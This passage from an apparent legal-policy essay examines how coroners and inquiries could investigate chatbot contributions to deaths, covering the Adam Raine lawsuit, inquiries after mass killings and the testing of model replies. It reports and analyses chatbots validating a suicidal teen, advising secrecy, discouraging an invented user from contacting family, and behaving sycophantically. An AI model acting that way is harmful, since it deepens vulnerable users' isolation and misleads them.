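The posts on Molly Russell's accounts existed before she saw them. The coroner could watch the same clips, and an expert could judge whether they were safe for a 14-year-old. A chatbot writes its replies in response to the user, so they depend on what the user asked, what the user said about themselves, and often weeks of earlier messages. Reading one reply alone can make a conversation look much better or worse than it was.

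The user also steers the conversation. Luca got his answer by giving a false reason for asking. That may matter in a lawsuit, where the company can blame the user for evading its safeguards. It matters less in an inquest, because a coroner has to decide whether ChatGPT's reply contributed to the death, not who was to blame for the reply.

A list of posts seldom reveals what a teenager thought of them, so the lawyers in Molly's case had to look for echoes of the posts in her notes. A chat log can show more, because the user's next message may show how they took the last reply, and the message times show how soon other events followed. The evidence is therefore better than in most social media cases, although it may be harder to agree on what it proves. Separately, technical tests are needed to establish whether the same system would give the same answers again.

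### The dispute over Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, died in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly for homework the previous September, and by March he was spending about four hours a day on it, according to his parents. They sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT had carried on a harmful conversation with him for months, given him advice on suicide and helped him write a note (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

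OpenAI replied in a court filing in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy, but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The journalist Loreben Tuquero (2025) reported that OpenAI also argued that the parents had quoted selectively from his chats, and that he had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

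In excerpts included in the parents' case, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT advised him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, said that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said" and called it disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

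A coroner in England would give OpenAI's arguments very different weights. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would matter, but they would not settle the question. Molly was already depressed and Whiting had been ill for years, yet in both cases the coroner found that something else had played a part. The breach of the terms would be almost irrelevant, because it concerns blame. The complaint about selective quotation is strong, because nobody should decide the point from excerpts chosen by one side. A coroner would need the whole log, which OpenAI had filed with the court under seal.

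The figure of more than 100 suggestions that Adam seek help is the hardest to interpret. It is evidence that ChatGPT's replies were often cautious, and some of those messages may have helped him for a time. But they do not show that the reply about keeping his plans hidden had no effect. ChatGPT also seems to have detected the danger repeatedly, yet the conversation continued. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a charity concerned with children's safety online, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while carrying on the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. A coroner would want to know when the messages appeared, what Adam wrote after each one, and whether they became rarer towards the end.

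No court had decided between the two accounts when Tuquero wrote in December 2025. A civil court would also have to consider whether OpenAI had been careless or its product was defective, which a coroner does not consider. A coroner could therefore find that the AI system contributed to the death, even if a California jury that saw the same log found OpenAI not liable.

### An invented case

Suppose Ruth, a 31-year-old with a history of depression, lives alone in Leeds. She loses her job in March and takes her own life in June. Her phone contains two months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, which gave her a helpline number a dozen times. On her last evening she wrote that she was thinking of ringing her sister, and the chatbot's reply discouraged her on the grounds that her sister had enough worries. A psychiatrist who has read the whole log tells the coroner that this reply probably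 deepened Ruth's isolation and played a real part in her death.

The ruling in Whiting's case allows the coroner to include the conversations in the inquest's scope, and O'Brien's case makes it risky to exclude them without reading them. If the coroner accepts the psychiatrist's evidence, the conclusion can mention the last conversation alongside Ruth's depression and the loss of her job. The helpline messages are part of the evidence but do not prevent that finding.

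Now suppose the psychiatrist says only that the reply may have played a part. The conversations stay within the inquest's scope, and the coroner can describe them in the findings of fact, but cannot find that they probably contributed.

If instead Ruth had deleted the log and the provider had not kept a copy, the coroner might have only her sister's belief that the chatbot was to blame. Whipple described the opinions of relatives as "a forensic world away" from an expert psychiatrist's evidence. The sister's suspicion would be a good reason to look for the log, but it could not take the log's place as evidence.

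Suppose the log survives but shows that Ruth had written farewell letters before her last conversation. It would be harder to prove that the AI system contributed to her death, but still possible, since Gritt found that a website had contributed to Leo Barber's death by probably reinforcing his decision to die.

If the last reply had urged Ruth to ring her sister but she had not, her family might still say that the provider should have sent someone to help her. They would then need evidence of what would probably have happened if the provider had done so. At the time of Adam's case, OpenAI's stated policy was not to refer people at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

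If a friend had sent Ruth the same message, it could have had the same effect on her, and the test for contribution would be the same as for a company. A coroner would probably be more reluctant to examine the friend's message in public, though, because the scope of an inquest depends partly on the public interest. The friend is a private individual, and the public would have less to learn.

Finally, suppose that Ruth had been a detained patient in a psychiatric hospital. The coroner would have to sit with a jury and hold the wider inquiry, which could cover whether anyone had noticed that she talked to a chatbot every night and why staff had let her. The coroner could also let the jury consider whether the conversations had possibly contributed to her death.

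### Should a coroner name the model?

There are serious objections to recording that a named AI system contributed to a death. People can already find dangerous information in books and on websites, and the person who died made a choice. The chatbot may have kept the person company and delayed the death by weeks, which a short conclusion is unlikely to mention. Newspapers would probably report the finding as a verdict against the company, although a coroner cannot decide liability. Other vulnerable people might learn from the coverage which chatbot to ask for dangerous information.

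There is also a practical objection, because inquests are supposed to be fairly quick. UK Inquest Law Blog's *‘Coronial Causation’ and avoiding speculation when setting the Scope of an inquest* quotes the Court of Appeal's description of an inquest as "relatively summary". After the O'Brien ruling, Weightmans' *Has the Court of Appeal opened the floodgates for Coroners* asked whether coroners would now have to explore speculative contributions to deaths. Many people now confide in chatbots, so families in many inquests could ask for months of conversations.

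Most of these objections would also apply to causes that coroners already record. Whipple accepted that a conclusion could state that Whiting's mental health had deteriorated because of the abrupt end of her benefit "by the Department". That wording names an organisation without calling it negligent. Doughty Street Chambers' *Dove (Part 1)* (2023) argues that an ordinary inquest can record facts from which readers may infer criticism, so long as the criticism is not explicit. A conclusion can also list several causes, so naming a chatbot does not mean ignoring the person's illness. The objection about free choice would rule out almost every contribution to a suicide, including those coroners have found.

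The number of cases is a better reason for caution, but the need for evidence will limit that number. A family has to show that the log contains something worth examining, and usually needs an expert to explain its effect. Many conversations will prove harmless or helpful, and the coroner can record that too.

A coroner who is worried about naming a company has other options. The published version of Gritt's report hides the name of the suicide website so that readers cannot use it to find the site. The inquest into the death of Arthur Soames heard that Bet365 had not intervened before February 2022, despite signs since December that his gambling was harming him. But the title of Leigh Day's *Inquest into death of Arthur Soames finds gambling disorder* gives the disorder and failings in his mental health care as contributing factors, not the company. Hiding the name makes less sense for ChatGPT,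 which is already widely known, and would make it harder for the public and other coroners to notice if the same system appeared in several inquests.

Coroners can do more about fairness to the company than about the other objections. A company that might face such a finding should have the chance to take part as an interested person, as the judges expected TikTok to do at Jools Sweeney's new inquest. The conclusion should identify the model and the dates of the conversations, because "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models. Adam was using GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released its successor by the time his parents sued.

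## Inquiries into mass killings and online harm

A public inquiry can examine and criticise a company more freely than a coroner can. Several governments have ordered investigations after mass killings by people who had spent a lot of time online, and the French parliament has investigated TikTok without being prompted by an attack. None of these investigations began as an inquiry into a chatbot, but the investigators needed evidence from technology companies, as a chatbot inquiry would, and some obtained much more than others.

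| Investigation | Platforms' conduct within its terms? | Main evidence about platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, New Zealand (2019–20) | No, expressly excluded | The attacker's own use of them |
| Nova Scotia, Canada (2020–23) | Not mentioned | Police use of Facebook and Twitter |
| Buffalo, New York (2022) | Yes, the main subject | Subpoenaed documents and public posts |
| TikTok and minors, France (2025) | Yes, the main subject | Sworn testimony and a public consultation |
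| Southport, England (2025 onwards) | Yes, as one subject among many | Account data, company witnesses and the attacker's devices |
| Bondi Beach, Australia (2026) | Yes, as part of a study of antisemitism | Expert reports and studies of public posts |

### Platforms outside the terms of reference

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Less than four weeks later, the New Zealand government set up the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Terrorist Attack on Christchurch Mosques and appointed Sir William Young, a Supreme Court judge, to chair it. According to the commission's *Establishment of the Royal Commission and our Terms of Reference*, the commissioners had to investigate the attacker's social media use, his travels, his contacts and how he got his guns. But the terms excluded the activity of any organisation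 outside the public sector, such as "media platforms".

The phrase is broad enough to include newspapers, and it must include Facebook and YouTube. The commissioners could therefore find out which sites the attacker had used, but not why Facebook had carried his broadcast or what YouTube had recommended to him. They could add other agencies whose conduct they thought relevant, and they added two government departments. The government was dealing with the companies separately through the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments that governments and technology firms agreed to in May 2019.

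The commissioners published their report, *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020), in November 2020, almost a year later than planned. The attacker told them that YouTube had been a much more important source of information and inspiration to him than far-right discussion boards, and they thought the other evidence was consistent with this. Their terms of reference did not allow them to ask YouTube about it.

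Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, researchers without legal powers, later found out much more about his life online by collecting messages from social media platforms for their book *He Told Us*. Massey University's *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* (2026), an opinion article, calls the gap between their discoveries and what the Commission disclosed "embarrassingly large", given its budget and its power to compel testimony. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had several more years and the Commission may have known things it chose not to publish. It suppressed the evidence of the agencies' chief executives for 30 years. Anjum Rahman, a member of the Commission's Muslim Community Reference Group, argued in *The gap at the heart of the Royal Commission* (2020) that the inquiry had real value but that its predetermined terms and lack of transparency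 had limited it.

The federal and Nova Scotian governments jointly set up Canada's Mass Casualty Commission after a man killed 22 people in Nova Scotia on 18 and 19 April 2020. Its three commissioners could summon witnesses and documents. Their terms of reference covered the police response, warnings to the public, access to guns and violence against women, but not online platforms. Social media was relevant mainly because the RCMP had warned residents through Facebook and Twitter instead of the emergency system that sends alerts to every phone. The commissioners' final report, *Turning the Tide Together* (2023), made 130 recommendations, many of them about the RCMP.

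The Mass Casualty Commission is more useful as an example of how to publish evidence. Its staff wrote narrative summaries, each covering a place or subject, and put them online with the source material. Its *Foundational Documents* page describes close to 40,000 pages of evidence and 230 video and audio files, and the collection was still growing. Families and other participants could propose witnesses where they thought a summary left something out, and the commissioners decided whom to call.

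The Commission's approach spared some people from describing the worst days of their lives in public, but many families felt that it also spared witnesses from difficult questions. In May 2022, lawyers for many of the families boycotted hearings after the commissioners let two senior RCMP officers testify without being questioned directly by those lawyers. That July, the killer's partner, who had survived his violence, answered questions only from the Commission's own lawyers. The commissioners had a duty to avoid further trauma, but they had to weigh the trauma of witnesses against that of families.

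Their method of publication would suit a case that depended on a long chat log, because readers could check the summary against the conversation itself. The inquiry would still have to withhold any passages that might help an imitator.

### Subpoenas after the Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Four days later, BTPM (2022), the local public broadcaster, reported that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, was investigating the streaming service Twitch, the chat service Discord and the anonymous message board 4chan at Governor Kathy Hochul's request. New York law lets a governor direct the attorney general to investigate matters of public safety and to subpoena witnesses and documents.

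This was not a public inquiry in the usual sense. It had no independent panel, and James is an elected official whose office also sues companies. On the day she announced the investigation, she called the companies "dangerous and hateful platforms". But her subject was narrow, she had the power to get company documents, and she published her findings after only five months, while the gunman was still awaiting trial.

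Her investigators reviewed thousands of pages, including policies and content from 4chan, 8kun, Reddit and Discord, according to ASIS International's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*. BuzzFeed News reported that the office had subpoenaed these documents. Amsterdam News' *AG James and Gov. Hochul release report* (2022) noted that they included internal and external material from several of the platforms. Internal policies can show what moderators were supposed to do.

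James concluded that the gunman used Discord, Reddit and 4chan to prepare, and streamed the attack on Twitch because he was "galvanized by his belief that others would be watching". Twitch stopped the stream after about two minutes, but people had already copied it. She also found that he was "first indoctrinated and radicalized through online platforms", according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022).

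The evidence for the first finding is much better than for the second. Companies keep records of when a stream started and stopped, and copies of it can be counted. The claim that 4chan radicalised someone depends on what he would have been like without it. The gunman had credited 4chan, but in a document he wrote for publicity. The coroner in Molly Russell's inquest had the same difficulty, but he had a psychiatrist's evidence, which the companies' lawyers could question. The companies in James's investigation had no hearing at which to question the evidence.

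In their main proposal, James and Hochul asked New York state lawmakers to make it a crime for a killer to create graphic images or videos of the killing, and to penalise people who shared them. James also blamed "a lack of oversight, transparency, and accountability" for the spread of extremist views online, as quoted in NCJA's *Online platforms influenced Buffalo shooter, state report finds*.

### Notices to X and Meta in the Southport Inquiry

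On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls, aged six, seven and nine, at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. In April 2025 the Home Secretary set up a statutory inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, to produce a definitive account of the attack and the events that led to it. The inquiry heard more than 90 live witnesses over nine weeks, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Southport Inquiry hearings conclude*. Fulford began with the bereaved families and the survivors. He gave the children anonymity, kept the most distressing evidence private and never used the attacker's name.

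Evidence from the attacker's devices, which police had seized, showed that about six minutes before he left home, he searched X for a video of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church that April. The bishop survived, and the stabbing was broadcast live because he streamed his services. The attacker had wiped his laptop's browsing history that morning and deactivated one of his X accounts, so the inquiry also needed records from the companies.

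In September 2025 Fulford served a notice on X under section 21 of the Inquiries Act, demanding the attacker's account details, communications and records of activity. According to the Southport Inquiry's first report (2026), X accepted notices only on paper, at its offices in Dublin. It supplied information such as when the attacker had been logged in and which accounts he followed, but refused to hand over posts, likes or messages because it believed US law prohibited this. Meta provided that kind of data from the attacker's Instagram accounts. Fulford declined to decide whether X was right about US law, but drew attention to the contrast with Meta.

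X was also slow to disclose the date of birth the attacker had entered for one of his accounts. On the evening of 3 November, the day before its witness was due to testify, X's lawyer told the inquiry that the company held this date. X argued that the original notice had not asked for the year of birth and insisted on a second notice. Fulford served it the next morning, but Deanna Khananisho, X's head of global government affairs, could not give the date when she testified that day. X supplied it on 14 November, a few hours before the deadline. The date was 1 January 1990, which would have made him 34.

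The attacker had probably used a different account on the morning of the attack, and X said it held no date of birth for that one. Fulford inferred that he had lied about his age there too, since he had done so on his other X account and on Instagram. X had only asked users to type in a date of birth, so Fulford concluded that weak age checks had let a 17-year-old search for the video from an adult account, and that he had probably watched it. X has since introduced checks by selfie or identity document to comply with the Online Safety Act. Fulford thought only that having the Act in force a year earlier "might" have made a difference, because the attacker often used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

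Meta's fuller answer was still incomplete because its records did not show pages that the attacker had only viewed. They therefore could not prove that he had seen the Instagram posts advertising the dance class. Fulford had no doubt that he had, because he had saved the venue's exact postcode on his phone. Molly Russell's lawyers had faced the same problem.

Fulford was most critical of what X did after the attack. In January 2025 ministers asked the platforms to remove the video of the bishop. TikTok and Meta replied that it was no longer on their services. X kept it up behind a warning because it considered the video newsworthy and said the bishop wanted people to be able to see it. Khananisho told the inquiry that removing it "under the guise of safety" would be "tyrannical overreach". Fulford accepted that X had acted lawfully and that free expression mattered, but he found it "deeply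 regrettable" that the company would not at least prohibit posts that showed the stabbing.

Fulford also found, in a passage quoted by the LBC journalist Henrys, that the material the attacker viewed "contributed to – and 'fed' – his already unhealthy fascination with violence". This finding concerns the attacker's state of mind and is more cautious than the Buffalo finding on radicalisation. Fulford did not say that the video had caused the attack. He placed much of the responsibility on public agencies and on the attacker's parents, who had set no limits on what he did online.

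Some of those agencies missed an internet record that was available. In 2019 the attacker's school obtained his browsing history for one day, which included searches for graphic injuries and at least one image of a school shooting. The school meant to pass the history to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, but the record did not reach the officer in charge of his case. She told the inquiry that she would have referred him to a panel of specialists if she had known the details.

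Fulford recommended that the government consider extending section 101, which lets Ofcom get a dead child's records for a coroner. This power does not cover the accounts of a killer whom the child never encountered online, and public inquiries cannot use it. He wanted coroners to be able to get killers' records through Ofcom, and inquiries to be able to get the records of both killers and dead children. Ofcom could then fine companies that refused, but companies could still object that US law forbids them to comply, as Google did in Leo Barber's case.

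### Phase 2 at Southport and the question of AI

The second phase of the Southport Inquiry is about young people who are fixated on violence but have no ideology. Its terms include the role of the internet and social media. The inquiry's *Approach to the Phase 2 Terms of Reference* (2026), a list of issues dated 1 May, covers recommendation algorithms, niche online communities, VPNs and ways to spot worrying patterns in people's online searches. It does not name AI chatbots, but its wording is broad enough to include them.

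That omission is surprising, since the list was drawn up less than three months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report published by Novinky.cz in November 2026, cites a count by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of the internet. The organisation had recorded more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and linked them to more than 70 deaths. These figures do not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, which an inquiry would have to work out.

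Fulford could still examine the subject. By July 2026 the inquiry had sent 69 requests for witness statements, including to X, Meta, Google, TikTok, Roblox and Snapchat, according to Vibe 107.6's *Southport inquiry chair says young people must be diverted from impulses*. At least one of these companies, Google, makes a widely used chatbot.

In November Sheen Handoo, X's compliance and safety lead, confirmed to the inquiry that adults in the UK could still watch the video of the bishop (Brahde, 2026, *Violent video watched by Southport killer still on X*). Handoo offered condolences to the victims and their families. The inquiry's barrister said this was X's first expression of regret, and asked whether it was an apology for the attacker having watched the video. Handoo said it was not. The inquiry aims to publish its second report by May 2027.

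### Outside experts in Australia

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Within four weeks the Australian government set up the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (2026) and appointed Virginia Bell, a former High Court judge, to lead it. Besides the attack, her terms of reference require her to examine what drives antisemitism in Australia and what to do about it, so her scope includes the effect of social media on society as a whole as well as on the gunmen.

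Bell's interim report on the attack, in April 2026, made 14 recommendations. She found that existing laws had not hindered the agencies' ability to prevent or respond to it, according to a statement by Albanese, Burke and Rowland, in *Interim Report of the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion*. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because parts of every chapter appear only in a confidential version for the federal and state governments, whereas Nova Scotia's commissioners had far fewer intelligence secrets to protect.

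The Commission turned to online hatred in its third set of public hearings, in the middle of the year. It had asked four experts for reports, and they proposed a legal duty of care for platforms, a compulsory licence to operate and changes to algorithms to reduce the spread of hateful content (Dowling, 2026, *Royal commission told US politics and Elon Musk are fuelling online hate*). The Commission also instructed the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, to write an expert report. *Online antisemitism and digital regulation* (Rose, Schwertheim and Collett, 2026), published in August, contains part of that report.

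The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, gave the Commission an analysis of public social media comments. It found large differences between platforms and between posts, with antisemitic comments making up less than 5 per cent of the visible discussion in some cases. Such a count can show where the problem is worst, but not what moderators had already deleted or how many people the platform had steered towards a post. Only the company has those figures. Bell's final report, due by 14 December 2026, should make clear what she required from the companies.

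Jewish witnesses received online abuse after giving evidence to the inquiry, and Bell publicly condemned the abuse, according to AP's *Inquiry into antisemitism in Australia condemns online hatred and bigotry targeting witnesses*. Bereaved parents who testify about a chatbot could face similar attacks.

### The French inquiry into TikTok

French members of parliament can conduct an inquiry themselves. On 13 March 2025, the National Assembly set up a commission of inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors and gave it six months, the legal maximum. Its chair was Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist, and its rapporteur, who leads the investigation and writes the report, was Laure Miller, from President Macron's party. Witnesses summoned by such a commission must attend and testify under oath, and refusing can bring two years in prison and a fine of €7,500. The rapporteur can also demand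 documents.

The commission heard TikTok managers, doctors, researchers, families and several influencers. One influencer, who appeared by video, ended the call partway through his hearing. In *Commission d'enquête parlementaire sur Tiktok*, a question from one member of parliament to a minister, Brun says the report drew on 178 experts and witnesses and 30,000 replies to a public consultation. Anyone, including children, could respond to the consultation, so the replies came from people who cared enough to answer. They are good evidence of what worried French families, but they can't show how often TikTok harms its users.

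Brun quotes Miller's report as calling TikTok one of the worst social networks and saying it was attacking the young and breaking the law. Delaporte told the press that he had referred the company to the Paris prosecutor because he believed it was endangering its users' lives. The commission proposed banning social media for children under 15 and imposing a "digital curfew" on older teenagers (e-Enfance's *Commission of inquiry into the effects of TikTok on young people*). At EU level, it called for more transparent algorithms and stricter enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it also proposed heavier penalties of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, although that is already the Act's maximum fine.

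In its reply, TikTok (2025) described its existing tools. If its system detected several videos in a row on certain sensitive themes, it would replace some of them with videos on other subjects. Users could filter out particular words and, since March 2023, reset their recommendations. To find out how well these tools protected children, the commission would have needed TikTok's data on what it recommended to them. The commission could legally demand documents, but many of TikTok's engineers and records are outside France, where a French criminal penalty is much less of a threat.

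Politicians have one advantage over judges in this work because they can turn their own proposals into a bill, but they are also more likely to have made up their minds beforehand. Miller had written the committee report on whether to set up the inquiry.

### Why some investigators got internal records

Of these investigations, only James's is known to have obtained internal policies from several platforms. Her terms covered the platforms, while those of the Christchurch commissioners did not allow them to investigate even a cooperative company. It also helped that Twitch, Discord and Reddit are American companies, which a New York court could have ordered to obey her subpoenas. The Stored Communications Act did not protect the policies because they are not users' messages.

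Fulford's notices were backed by a criminal penalty, but that did not guarantee he would get the data he asked for. In 2012 Facebook had relied on US law to resist the Daftary family's subpoena. Thirteen years later, as Meta, it gave Fulford's inquiry the contents of a user's accounts, while X refused. The difference seems to have come from the companies' own choices. Fulford could have asked the High Court to enforce his notice, but he had to finish the first phase in about a year, and a dispute over American law could easily have lasted longer. He had the attacker's devices, so he could manage without X's data. An inquiry that depended on a chat log might have to go to court.

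Investigators also have to ask for the right records and people. Fulford's September notice to X concerned the attacker's accounts, not the company's decision-making. Khananisho had not been at X when it decided that the video complied with its rules, and she took no part in its answer to ministers, so she could not explain either.

Even a weak power to require disclosure is more useful when a hearing is close. The night before its witness testified, X disclosed that it had a date of birth. Facebook likewise sent its first data in Molly Russell's case the night before a hearing. Such late disclosure leaves lawyers no time to read the material. An inquiry could avoid some of this delay by holding an early hearing solely about disclosure, at which a company's representative would have to explain what it holds.

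Public material can make up for some of what companies withhold. Wilson and Dziwulski could trace the Christchurch attacker because he had posted publicly, and the Online Hate Prevention Institute could count comments because they were also public. An inquiry could seldom do the same with chatbot conversations, which are normally private.

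## Reconstructing what a computer system did

An investigator usually has to get a chatbot conversation from the user's phone or from the provider. Even a complete chat log contains only what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. The investigator needs other records to find out why the chatbot gave a particular reply and whether it might give the same reply to someone else, and the provider holds nearly all of them.

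### The records behind a chat log

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Besides the user's message, that text includes hidden instructions that the provider puts before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Many chatbots also add notes about the user stored from earlier conversations, and some add web pages they have just fetched. The log on the user's phone usually doesn't include these additions.

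In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that xAI blamed a change to Grok's hidden instructions. An investigator with thousands of users' logs would have seen that something was wrong, but not why.

Most large providers also run separate filters that scan conversations for signs of danger. A filter may block a reply or alert the company's staff, who then decide what to do. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff and managers made the crucial decision after such an alert.

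| Record | Who holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Provider, and sometimes the user's device | The user deletes it, or the provider's retention period runs out |
| Exact model version | Provider | The provider updates the model under the same name |
| Hidden instructions | Company that runs the chatbot | The company overwrites them and keeps no old copy |
| Stored memory | Provider | The user clears it, or later conversations change it |
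| Safety filter alerts | Company that runs the filter | The company deletes them on a different schedule from the log |
| Staff review decisions | Provider, in case notes, emails and messages | Staff delete messages, or the company claims legal privilege |
| Pre-release test results | Model's developer, and sometimes outside testers | They seldom disappear, but may cover an earlier version |
| Records of known faults | Developer, and people who complained | Nobody logged the complaint as a fault |

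One company may run a chatbot on another company's model. The operator of a counselling app, for example, might hold the log and the hidden instructions, while the model's developer holds the test results. A coroner who writes only to the company named on the app could miss the developer's evidence.

Investigators usually have little time to obtain conversation records before a company deletes them. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of August 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. The conversations a coroner most needs may therefore be kept longest, but only if a filter flagged them.

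### The deleted ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could see how often it had repeated their articles to users. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in the case, asked the federal court in Manhattan to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had destroyed or concealed that evidence.

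According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They allege that after the lawsuit began, it made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that it destroyed billions more because users had deleted them or switched off saving. OpenAI's figures, which are blacked out in the public version of the motion, include conversations in Temporary Chat, a mode for people who do not want a conversation kept.

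On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the logs it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI objected that the order covered people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, including those who had chosen to delete their chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company fought the demand and restored users' control over their conversations. The publishers say the deletions never stopped. In February 2026 Wang told the parties that "how and whether" OpenAI had obeyed her order was still at issue.

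The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million. OpenAI replaced more than a million of those because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In December 2025 it delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation, most of them made by an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI sent a less heavily redacted version the next month.

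The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI could search. Vincent Monaco, who testified for the company, said in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. The publishers say that when they questioned Monaco again in April 2026, they learned that OpenAI had already run searches for their articles and held 78 million conversations with users' identities removed.

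A lawyer for the publishers accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on disclosure (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In March, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions but ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). At the start of November, the court had still not ruled on the main question, whether copyright law allows the training (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

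Much of the testimony behind the motion is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI misled the court. But Wang's criticism of the redactions is on record, and it came after the publishers had spent months negotiating with the help of large law firms, something a bereaved family could not do.

A coroner's search would be easier than the publishers', because the coroner needs one person's account, whereas the publishers were looking for traces of their articles in billions of strangers' conversations. OpenAI had no trouble finding Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. But someone in distress may delete a conversation or use Temporary Chat so that nobody finds it. OpenAI told Wang's court in May 2026 that it keeps material for 30 days even when it is marked for deletion, "so that we can go back". A letter that reaches the company within a month of the last conversation may therefore save it,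 but a later one probably won't.

The argument over searching also suggests that a coroner should not accept a company's first answer about what it can retrieve. The coroner could usefully ask for a statement from someone who works with the stored data, and ask whether the company has ever run a similar search for its own purposes.

### Asking the model again

Typing the dead person's last message into the chatbot can mislead investigators, because the chatbot may give a harmful reply the person never received, or a harmless one when the original was harmful.

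A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely pieces. A different choice early in a reply changes the probabilities for everything after it, so the same question can produce a warning on one occasion and dangerous advice on another. Investigators can reduce the randomness if they know the temperature and the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change the result.

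The model may also have changed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, but soon withdrew the update because it had made the model too agreeable. Adam Raine had died two weeks earlier. Anyone who tested his questions on GPT-4o that weekend would have been using a more flattering version than he had, under the same name. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. If the company needed time to work that out with full access, an outside investigator without it would have had little chance of doing so.

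Eventually the company withdraws the model altogether. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when Luca Cella Walker died in May 2025, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, a few weeks before his inquest. If the company keeps a copy of a retired model, it could run the tests itself or let an expert do so.

Repeated trials avoid some of these problems because they measure how often a reply occurs instead of trying to recreate it once. In the invented case of Ruth, a chatbot discouraged her from ringing her sister on the night Ruth died. If the provider still has the same version of the model, its hidden instructions and the information stored about Ruth, an expert can run the conversation 200 times, up to and including her last message, and count the replies that discourage the call. The expert can then repeat the test with only her last message, and again with the provider's current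 model.

| What the expert runs | Runs | Discouraging replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, same version | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Last message alone, same version | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Whole conversation, current version | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Allowing for chance, the chatbot probably gives this kind of reply between 10 and 21 per cent of the time when it is given the whole conversation, so the reply was unusual but not a fluke. When given only the last message, it replies this way about a fifteenth as often, which suggests that the earlier messages made the reply more likely. A coroner who tested only the last message, as a journalist might, would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was almost always safe.

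The zero in the last row is encouraging but does not prove that the provider has solved the problem. If the current model still gave the bad reply 1.5 per cent of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance of not seeing it in 200 runs. The risk also grows with repetition. If Ruth had mentioned her sister on twelve evenings, with a 15 per cent chance of a discouraging reply each time, the chance of at least one would have been 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86 per cent.

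None of these figures changes the finding about Ruth's own death. The log proves that she received the reply, and whether it affected her is a question for the psychiatrist. The trials are more useful for deciding whether other people are at risk, and so whether the coroner should send a prevention of future deaths report. Without the log, the expert would have to guess what Ruth had written, and the trials would only test how the system responds to that guess.

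### Horizon's fault records

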